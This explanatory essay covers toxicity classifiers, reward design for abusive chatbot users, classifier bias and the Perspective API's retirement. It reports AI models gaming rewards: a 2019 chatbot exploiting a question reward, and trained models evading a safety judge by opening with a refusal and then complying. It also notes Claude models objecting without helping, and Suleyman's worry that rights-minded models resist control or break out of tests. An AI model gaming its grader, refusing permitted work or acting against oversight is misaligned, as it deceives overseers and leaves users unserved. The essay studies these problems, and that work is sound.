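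Anthropic let Claude leave conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and presents the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

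Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks this line of reasoning is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, he argues that AI systems don't feel or suffer and that consciousness is very likely biological. He also objects that the evidence is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats its moral status as an open question, Claude then expresses uncertainty about it, and people take this as evidence that Claude may have moral status.

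Suleyman's larger worry is about control, because a model trained to think it may have rights could come to act as if it were entitled to them. He asks readers to imagine this in systems that can already coordinate a break-out from a test. TechSpot reports that when Suleyman was asked in a later interview whether Microsoft would follow Anthropic's approach, he replied, "No. Not while I'm around."

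The point about circularity seems right to me. What a model writes about its own distress is weak evidence when training has shaped how it writes about itself. But this is a reason to discount both reports and denials of distress, and it doesn't support Suleyman's flat statement that there is nothing there. He bases that statement on the biological view of consciousness, and he himself says that the science is unsettled.

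His argument about control matters more here because it concerns what developers should train. Anthropic calls the feature low-cost, and it does place little burden on users. Suleyman is concerned with how a model is affected by learning that its own welfare is a reason to act. I know of no experiment that measures the size of that effect.

Much of the dispute makes no difference to what a model should say to the man with the spreadsheet. "I'm happy to fix this, but please drop the insults" makes no claim about feelings, so even a company that regards its chatbot as a tool could train it to say that. Suleyman would want developers to train out "It hurts me when you say that", because it claims feelings, and even Anthropic, given its uncertainty, has little reason to encourage it. Both sides can also accept some reasons for ending a conversation, such as stopping a pointless exchange or clearing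 the abusive text from the model's context.

### Rewarding a good reply

A toxicity penalty can't teach any of these distinctions, because nearly all the options in the table at the start are civil, as was the 2019 chatbot's "you're cute". To show what a penalty does, I use an example with five possible replies to the spreadsheet user and assume the original model is equally likely to give each. I invented the toxicity scores, and gave the reply that sets a boundary a slightly higher one because it mentions insults and a classifier may react to the word.

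The formula and its weights are the same as before: 2 for toxicity and 0.5 for the KL term.

| Reply | Toxicity | Share after penalty alone | Share with a reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned insult | 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| "You're cute" | 0.05 | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| Ending the conversation | 0.02 | 27.6% | 6.9% |
| Boundary and corrected formula | 0.10 | 20.1% | 37.3% |
| Corrected formula only | 0.03 | 26.6% | 49.3% |

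The penalty alone nearly eliminates the returned insult, as intended. But leaving is now the most likely reply, by a small margin, because a short farewell gets the lowest toxicity score from the classifier. The last column shows the effect of adding 1 to the reward of any reply that makes real progress on the task. The two useful replies then account for 87% of the total probability.

If the developer wants the model to set a boundary after sustained abuse, the reward can include a bonus for doing so. In this example the bonus has to exceed 0.14, the amount the boundary now loses for its higher toxicity score. The bonus should apply only after repeated insults, and probably only once per conversation. Otherwise the model can earn it by complaining in every reply, much as the 2019 chatbot exploited its question reward. The bonus should also depend on progress, or a model may learn to object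 and do nothing more, as the Claude models often did.

Judging whether a reply makes progress takes a grader with the whole conversation and a written rule. Guey and colleagues' results suggest keeping the grader's questions narrow, since their judges were much better at spotting an unconditional exit than at spotting withdrawal in general. For example, "Does the reply contain a corrected formula?" is a better question than "Is the reply constructive?". For a spreadsheet, a program can also check that the formula works, which stops the model from earning the reward with long but useless code.

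The rule also has to depend on who is being abused. When the user wants a cruel message for Maria, writing it mustn't count as progress, however polite the model is to the user. The model should be penalised separately for agreeing that she is thick, since the toxicity penalty may miss it. And where somebody may be in danger, the model should be penalised far more heavily for ending the conversation than it is here.

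None of this works unless the training conversations include abusive users, and the 2019 chatbot's self-play mostly lacked them. Scripts like those of Guey and colleagues would be a start, but a simulated user who reacts to what the model says would be better, because the reward could then reflect whether the problem got solved and the abuse died down over the whole conversation.

I would be careful with that second measure, because the quickest way to stop a user shouting is often to give in. If he is shouting because the model won't say that his holiday in Spain is a business expense, rewarding the model for calming him down will teach it to say so.

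## What do toxicity classifiers get wrong?

A toxicity classifier can flag a harmless text (a false alarm) or let a toxic one through (a miss). Many errors of both kinds happen because classifiers learn which words tend to appear in texts that raters called toxic, and those words are an unreliable guide to whether a text insults anybody.

### Harmless sentences about gay people

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments containing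 "gay" that were toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58.

For a classifier that used only that one word, 0.58 would be the right score on this data. The rest of the sentence should correct the score, but the data contained only about 270 harmless comments with the word, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by putting identity words into fixed sentences, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all …"). This gave them 77,000 examples that differed only in known ways. A fair classifier should raise false alarms equally often for every identity word, so they added up how far each word's false-alarm rate was from the overall rate.

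They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that each overrepresented word appeared in toxic and harmless texts in normal proportions. The sum of the differences fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages left it slightly higher, at 77.72. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The overrepresented words were therefore a cause of the unevenness, but most of it remained after the correction.

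Commercial classifiers can also mistake the mention of a minority group for hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, during 2024. When a minority group's name replaced a majority group's in an otherwise identical sentence, the hate score usually rose. The average rise was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service seemed the least affected. In a sample of false alarms, neutral sentences containing an identity word made up 27% of Microsoft's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of those from Jigsaw's Perspective.

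More recent training data may not help much if it has the same imbalance. In HateXplain, one of the audited datasets, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities were labelled "hate speech". Classifiers raise the same false alarms on text written by a language model, according to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

### African American English

Classifiers can also penalise a dialect in text that mentions no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

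Sap and colleagues studied two large collections of labelled tweets, using a program that estimates dialect from vocabulary. In the first collection, the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and looked at its false alarms.

| Training data | False alarms, African American English | False alarms, white-aligned English |
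|---|---|---|
| First collection ("offensive") | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection ("abusive") | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These false alarms are on tweets that the raters had not put in that category, so the classifiers added their own errors to any bias in the labels. The 46.3% rate is partly due to how the first collection was built. Its creators searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and 77% of the resulting tweets were labelled "offensive", so a classifier trained on them will tend to apply that label too often. That doesn't explain why the rate was five times as high for one dialect as for the other.

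Part of the problem is that raters usually see a tweet with no information about its author. In a further experiment, Sap and colleagues asked raters whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without such information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the raters learned which dialect the tweet was in, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge, but adding a line of information takes almost no effort.

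The bias extends beyond those two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found it in classifiers trained on each of the five datasets it examined. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of dialect, which substantially reduced the false alarms with little loss of accuracy. But *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of toxicity and sentiment tools, including Perspective and Detoxify, and still found the bias in most of them.

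Classifiers also misjudge other communities that have their own ways of talking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which a popular scoring service rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Mock insults between friends use much the same words as real ones, and white nationalists can write politely.

### Raters with different beliefs

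So far, "false alarm" has meant that a classifier disagreed with the raters' label. Goyal and colleagues found that such labels differ between groups of raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind such differences.

In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and then filled in questionnaires. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, for example by asking why there is no white history month. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. This scale therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters (0.51² = 0.26). Raters who thought that hate speech does serious harm found the posts more offensive (0.45). Attachment to traditional values best predicted how offensive raters found harmless posts with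 swear words, though the correlation was weaker (0.25).

The raters' own race made only a small difference. On average, Black raters scored the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. The two groups did not clearly differ on posts in African American English. Recruiting a racially mixed panel is a good idea, but it won't by itself produce a range of opinions.

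Suppose that 70% of people with one outlook would object to a comment, and 30% of people with another. A panel drawn three-quarters from the first group will give it

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60,

and a panel with the opposite mix will give it 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the comment is toxic according to one panel and harmless according to the other. Neither panel has made a mistake, and a classifier could reproduce either verdict perfectly. More raters of the same kind would only make each panel's answer more precise.

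Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of how racist posts were. On prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in them. They call this a pilot study, and the difference is borderline statistically significant. Both correlations are low, so Perspective did not match either group well on these posts.

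A written policy can settle some of these disputes by stating whose standard applies. The people who write the policy then make a choice that would otherwise depend on which raters were selected, but at least others can see and criticise that choice.

### Insults without offensive words

An insult can rely on stereotype, sarcasm or insinuation without using any offensive words. Hartmann and colleagues cite a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. They tested the five services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of such implicit hate speech, and on HateXplain, a much more explicit set of short posts written by people. Each test had roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

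| Service | Implicit hate missed | Harmless texts flagged (ToxiGen) | Explicit hate missed | Harmless texts flagged (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. It would imply an accuracy of about 81%, but Hartmann and colleagues report 70.3%, which corresponds to missing about 54% of toxic texts. The other services' miss rates are consistent with their reported accuracies.

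All five services missed more hate when it was implicit and flagged more harmless texts in the explicit dataset. Both errors would be expected from a classifier that relies on certain words, because it would miss hate that lacks them and flag harmless posts that contain them. Positive words can also mislead a classifier. "Lucky" and "health" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's service classifying hateful statements as harmless.

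Perspective's 75.4% miss rate on ToxiGen depends partly on the threshold. A randomly chosen hateful statement from the dataset scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so the scores did contain information about implicit hate, but most hateful statements scored below the threshold. A developer could lower it to catch more of them, but would also get more false alarms. ToxiGen's use of machine-written statements doesn't fully explain the misses, because Perspective also missed 55% of the statements in a dataset of implicit hate written by people.

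Toxicity classifiers may make more mistakes as chatbots become more articulate. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors are less accurate on hate speech from newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary. A cruel remark from a fluent chatbot is also less likely to resemble the angry web comments that older classifiers were trained on.

### "Yes, exactly"

A classifier that receives only the reply must give "Yes, exactly" the same score every time. If the phrase follows a cruel remark in one conversation out of 200 and is harmless in the others, the best possible score is 0.005. That score is correct on average but far too low for the one toxic reply, and more training data can't change that.

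Including the user's message makes it possible to classify the reply correctly, but it can also cause a new kind of error. If the user has written a slur, a classifier that reacts to individual words may flag the exchange however the chatbot responds. It would then give "No, that's a vile thing to say about her" the same label as "Yes, exactly". Existing services already wrongly flag some counter-speech, in which people object to hate. It made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues.

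A classifier has to distinguish replies that endorse abuse from replies that object to it, and high overall accuracy doesn't prove that it can. The ToxiChat collection, in which people marked whether replies agreed with offensive comments, could be used to test this directly. A simpler test is to pair the same abusive message with one reply that agrees and another that objects, and check whether the classifier labels them differently.

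### Spelling and other languages

Misspellings cause fewer errors now that many classifiers process fragments of words or raw bytes. In the 2024 audit, unusual spellings accounted for at most 3% of any service's misses. The test data did not consist of deliberate evasions, however, so a determined user would probably get more past the classifier. Misspellings are a minor issue in a chatbot's own replies because language models rarely misspell words unless asked to.

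Language makes a larger difference. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, labelled by trained native speakers. These tweets reflect what a classifier would process in ordinary use, whereas most datasets over-sample hateful posts. The main samples covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

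In each language, the best conventional classifier the researchers could find was Perspective's score for identity attacks. No threshold caught most of the hate speech without also producing many false alarms. The classifier performed particularly poorly in the non-European languages. It also did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has far more training data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the differences.

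The false alarms were mainly tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate speech to discuss it. Some of the rude tweets would be correct flags under a rule against insults, so the number of false alarms depends on what the developer wants to catch.

### From comment sections to chatbots

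People mostly state their views on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions. A polite request for a racist joke has few of the features of a toxic comment.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat* (a different dataset from ToxiChat) from 10,166 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. They labelled 7.1% of the messages toxic. They measured each classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are toxic, and *recall*, the share of toxic messages that it flags. F1 combines the two. The last three rows of the table show the same small language model trained on different data.

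| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 |
| Trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| Trained on six older datasets together | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| Trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 97% of the toxic ones. About a quarter of those were jailbreaks, which often contain no offensive language. Even without them, its recall would be only about 3%. Training on messages to a chatbot helped far more than adding older datasets, which suggests the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

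The 97% of toxic messages that Perspective missed were written by users, and the labels cover undesirable requests as well as rude language. The figure therefore doesn't show how many toxic replies Perspective would miss. A chatbot's retaliation, such as "you're an idiot", is the kind of sentence Perspective was trained on. The low recall matters more to a developer who wants to find abusive users or remove their messages from training data.

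### When toxic replies are rare

A classifier can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 50 are toxic. A classifier that catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 45 toxic replies and 199 non-toxic ones.

- True alarms: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
- Precision: 45 / (45 + 199) = 18%

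More than four in five flags are wrong because harmless replies far outnumber toxic ones. To reach 90% precision while still catching 45 toxic replies, the classifier could raise only 5 false alarms, or one per 2,000 harmless replies.

Test sets that contain a lot of toxic text hide this effect. If half of the replies were toxic, the same classifier would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 94, compared with an F1 of 31 on the 10,000 realistic replies.

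On average across languages, 0.29% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled were hateful, and about half of those were among the 3.2% with the highest classifier scores. At these rates, somebody who checked the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets in a million would find about 1,450 hateful ones, which is fewer than one in 20. This is far too inaccurate for automatic removal, but hateful tweets are still roughly 16 times as common in that group as in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide which tweets human moderators look at first.

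A second classifier can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 toxic replies among the 244 flagged and only 4 of the 199 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. Two classifiers trained on similar comments would do much worse, since both might wrongly flag a harmless sentence containing the word "gay". Requiring both classifiers to flag a reply would also discard many true cases if they detect different things, like the two that barely agreed in the audit by Zeng and colleagues.

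### Judges with a written policy

Moderation models that take a written policy and the whole conversation as input can connect "Yes, exactly" with the remark it answers. They also score well on standard tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) compared several on a range of moderation tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had an F1 of 90.5. AdaGuard, a guard model with only 4 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 26B, a Google model with no special training in moderation, both had 90.3. When policies were supplied at the time of use, AdaGuard scored 88.2 and Gemma 88.8.

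These results are much better than any in the ToxicChat table, although the tests are different. But the classifier in the example of rare toxic replies would score an F1 of 94 on a balanced test, so one with an F1 of 90 could still be wrong about most of what it flags in ordinary use. Tonneau and colleagues found this problem in GPT-5.1, a leading model of late 2025, which caught much of the hate speech in their representative tweets but had very low precision.

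More complicated policies cause further errors. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 guard models on policies supplied with the conversation, and found the models "far from reliable", especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Even a ban on insults with an exception for requested roasts contains such a dependency. Evaluating each rule separately improved the results, consistent with Guey and colleagues' experience that judges do better on narrow questions.

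It is less clear whether a judge should write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that removing the written reasoning from a guard model, while keeping everything else the same, did not reduce its accuracy. A much lighter classifier without reasoning matched a large reasoning guard and caught more violations under a strict limit on false alarms, which matters when violations are rare. One explanation is that current tests are too easy for reasoning to make a difference. The lighter classifier also accepts at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so a long quarrel would not fit.

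Written reasoning can also be misleading. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained judges at Meta for three of the company's own moderation tasks. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The models increasingly produced justifications to fit the expected label instead of applying the policy. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61. Even then, 46% of the flags were wrong. (In another experiment on the same task, the same base model reached 0.87, so the set-up makes a large difference.)

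The judges' scores were also nearly all close to 0 or 1, because a model's answer is usually fixed by the time it has written an explanation. This left little room for choosing a threshold. On one task, a threshold strict enough for 90% precision caught only 5% of violations. Liu and colleagues then had the model give a first verdict, answer several specific questions about the content and give a final verdict. This caught 59% of violations at the same precision.

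### Judges that disagree

Models that judge toxicity can label the same text differently. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that language models often disagree markedly about hate speech and don't share a single, stable definition of it. Human raters disagree in a similar way, but disagreement between models is easier to overlook because most developers use only one model as a judge and never see how another would have labelled the text.

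Even a single model can judge the same text differently when irrelevant parts of its instructions change. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four language models by instructing them to adopt each of 16 personality types and then classify hate speech. The verdicts varied with the personality as well as with the model. One small model, Ministral 8B, often disagreed with the human labels on 70% or more of the texts in one dataset. A rate that high suggests that the set-up didn't suit the model, and it shouldn't be taken as typical of the models now used as judges. Still, the effect of personality is a good reason to test a phrase such as "You are a strict moderator" before using it in a judge's instructions.

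Language models have not solved the problem of implicit insults either. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that both open and commercial models had limited ability to detect nuanced hate speech and implicit racial or gender bias. The best models of late 2026 are considerably more capable and probably do better. But a high overall F1 doesn't show whether the remaining errors are spread evenly. For example, a model could score 90 while making most of its mistakes on African American English.

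Developers can test for some of these biases without new human labels by comparing pairs of texts that should get the same verdict, as Dixon and colleagues did. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that gave different verdicts to "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". The same method works for a text written in two dialects, or a policy with its rules in two different orders. If a judge's verdict changes from one run to the next, averaging several runs makes it steadier, but doesn't remove a bias present in every run. Liu and colleagues found that four or five runs were enough to steady the verdict.

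## What goes wrong when one classifier both trains and grades a model?

A classifier's toxicity score is reasonable evidence of how toxic a model is if the model hasn't been trained to lower that score. Once developers use the score as a penalty, training removes the insults that the classifier recognises and leaves the ones it misses. If they then grade the model with the same classifier, the score will fall sharply whether or not the missed insults have become rarer.

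### How a falling score can hide insults

An invented example shows how much the score can differ from the truth. Suppose a classifier scores every reply it flags 0.9 and every other reply 0.1. The third column of the table applies the penalty formula with the same weights as before, 2 for toxicity and 0.5 for the KL term. The last column also adds one point of reward for every insult, because the raters found insults funny.

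| Reply | Before training | With the penalty | With the penalty, if people enjoy insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, flagged | 6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Insult, missed | 2% | 2.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmless, not flagged | 88% | 97.3% | 84.0% |

With the penalty alone, the share of replies that the classifier flags falls from 10% to under 0.5%. The true share of insults falls much less, from 8% to 2.5%, and the classifier misses nearly nine in ten of the remaining insults. In the last column, insults make up 15.8% of replies, almost double the original 8%, but the classifier flags only 1.9% of replies.

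Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using one reward model in place of human judgment and optimising a chatbot against a second model that imitated the first imperfectly. As the chatbot moved further from its original version, its score from the first model rose and then fell. The KL term helped little. At a given distance from the original version, it raised the second model's score without measurably raising the first's.

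More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so developers can safely move the model about twice as far, for about 1.4 times the gain. Toxicity classifiers learn from labelled comments instead of comparisons, so these figures don't carry over exactly.

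The problem extends beyond toxicity. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalising only the misbehaviour a monitor detects can leave undetected misbehaviour in place, and that a developer might wrongly conclude that none remains.

Some researchers still rely on one classifier. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) measures toxicity with Perspective alone, so that its results can be compared with earlier papers. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used the same classifier to choose training examples and to grade the result. They had a small Google model reply to toxic comments and trained it with DPO to prefer the replies that scored lowest. Toxic replies to 100 test comments fell from 23% to 11%. Two versions trained on signals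 from the model's internal activity reached 14% and 15%. A difference of three or four replies would be weak evidence with any classifier, and this one had also been used to train the version that appeared to do best.

### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared automatic scores with human judgments in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried several ways to make it less toxic. One was to drop training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, and the strictest threshold kept only 22% of them. Another was to generate up to four continuations and stop at the first one that a separate classifier rated as safe. A third, PPLM, steers the model's internal activity while it writes. All of these methods favour text that a classifier scores as harmless, although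 none of them is reinforcement learning.

With the strongest combinations, the chance that Perspective classified at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 1% for non-toxic sentence openings, and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones.

People then rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters for each text. The raters also found that toxicity had fallen, and versions with lower average Perspective scores mostly got lower average toxicity ratings from people. The scores were therefore still useful for comparing versions, but had become unreliable for judging individual texts. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic after detoxification than before. After the strongest treatments, most of these high scores were false alarms.

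Presumably the obvious insults disappear first, so the remaining high scores increasingly have other causes. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Training that model to score even lower would partly teach it to avoid the word.

Welbl and colleagues also found a gap between dialects that human raters did not confirm. They gave the strictly filtered model the openings of tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English. Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the African American English openings and 14% of the white-aligned ones. The average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for white-aligned English. Each average comes from only 100 texts and has a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04, so there could still be a modest difference in either direction.

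### Whose language the model loses

The table's third row matters as much as the second. The model also produces less of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, much of which is about minorities or in their dialects. This lowers the toxicity score, so the loss looks like progress.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the damage to GPT-2 from four detoxification methods. For most of them, they compared the model's perplexity on harmless tweets before and after treatment, with higher perplexity meaning worse prediction. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Untreated GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English that it had on white-aligned English. This ratio grew as they increased the strength of another method,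 GeDi, and was almost 400 at the highest strength they plotted.

That extreme setting would make a model useless for most purposes, but crowd workers also noticed a difference at ordinary settings. They compared the treated models' continuations with GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but the treated models' text was consistently worse after prompts in African American English than after prompts in white-aligned English, especially at staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often after the African American English prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labelled data behind all four methods, and think some of the overall loss of quality came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

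A good average can hide even a severe loss. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much filtering a model's output can worsen its *loss*, the natural logarithm of perplexity. Imagine a filter that rejects 99% of texts about actresses. For a text of n words, it adds at most

−ln(0.01) / n

to the loss per word. With 100 words this is 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%, though the model now hardly ever writes about actresses. A small change in perplexity is therefore no proof that a group has been spared.

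Reward models trained on human preferences may have related faults. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, rewrote a standard test of 17 such models in African American English by applying grammatical and phonetic rules. All 17 became worse at choosing the better of two replies, by 4 percentage points on average. The models also tended to favour answers in mainstream English when the user's message was in African American English. (Whether an assistant should adopt a user's dialect is another question, and the researchers leave it to the speakers.)

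All 17 models gave lower average scores to answers rewritten by rules into African American English than to the originals, but this may be because rule-based text sounds odd. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 gave the African American English version a higher average score, though some only marginally. The evidence that the models are less accurate on the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

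### Reinforcement learning against a safety judge

The most direct recent test of reinforcement learning concerns harmful assistance rather than rude language. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using scores from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful, as the reward. Two other judges, which played no part in the reward, measured the harm. The paper tracked how many harmful replies Jev confidently passed and what share of all remaining harm these made up.

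When the reward was Jev's probability, the number of harmful replies that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, according to the main reference judge, Qwen3Guard. In the principal run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful requests. Missed replies made up a larger share of the remaining harmful replies in most runs, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. This is milder than the invented example, where missed insults became slightly more common. One possible reason is that training against the harm Jev detected also made the models more cautious in general.

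The result changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the probability with a binary reward of 1 for probabilities below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The harm that Jev confidently missed then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. In the same runs, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the model. The rise in missed harm was concentrated in medical and mental-health questions, and the second reference judge found no clear change there. The result is still a good reason to be wary of converting a toxicity score to pass or fail before using it as a reward.

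The choice of grader also affected the result in another experiment, where WildGuard, an open safety classifier, supplied the reward. Qwen3Guard's labels showed no increase in missed harm, but the second reference judge's labels showed a rise from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the replies behind that rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for.

Of the replies that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, human annotators judged only 13.3% harmful, so the reference judges had overstated the missed harm at least sevenfold. But the annotators also called ten confidently passed replies harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one of them. The two annotators often disagreed, and they never agreed that any of these ten was harmful. Some of the blind spot may therefore be cases with no clear answer.

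### The case of Perspective

For much of the past decade, researchers used Perspective to measure how toxic a model was. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

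Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained models on the labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. If a model had learned one of Perspective's errors, the test would count that error as correct.

Perspective's scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number to cite, and did not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent old texts through the service again. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 sentence openings had counted as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 did by February 2023.

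The change was large enough to alter conclusions about models. HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford, listed 37 models with the scores they received when they were added. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored output, 13 models got a different toxicity rate and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, though HELM was only about six months old. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones could have claimed an improvement that came entirely from the update.

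Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss an insult in the third paragraph of a long chatbot reply. They deny that a score corresponds to the share of raters who would object, because Jigsaw's early technical documentation describes scores normalised on a set of texts, half of them toxic. This contradicts the documentation's explanation of a 0.8 score as "eight out of ten people", and outsiders can't determine which account is right without the model and its training records.

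After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or repeat an old measurement. Jigsaw says demand for this kind of standalone tool has fallen, and it is not offering direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and compare the scores, but they can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored replies from next year's chatbots.

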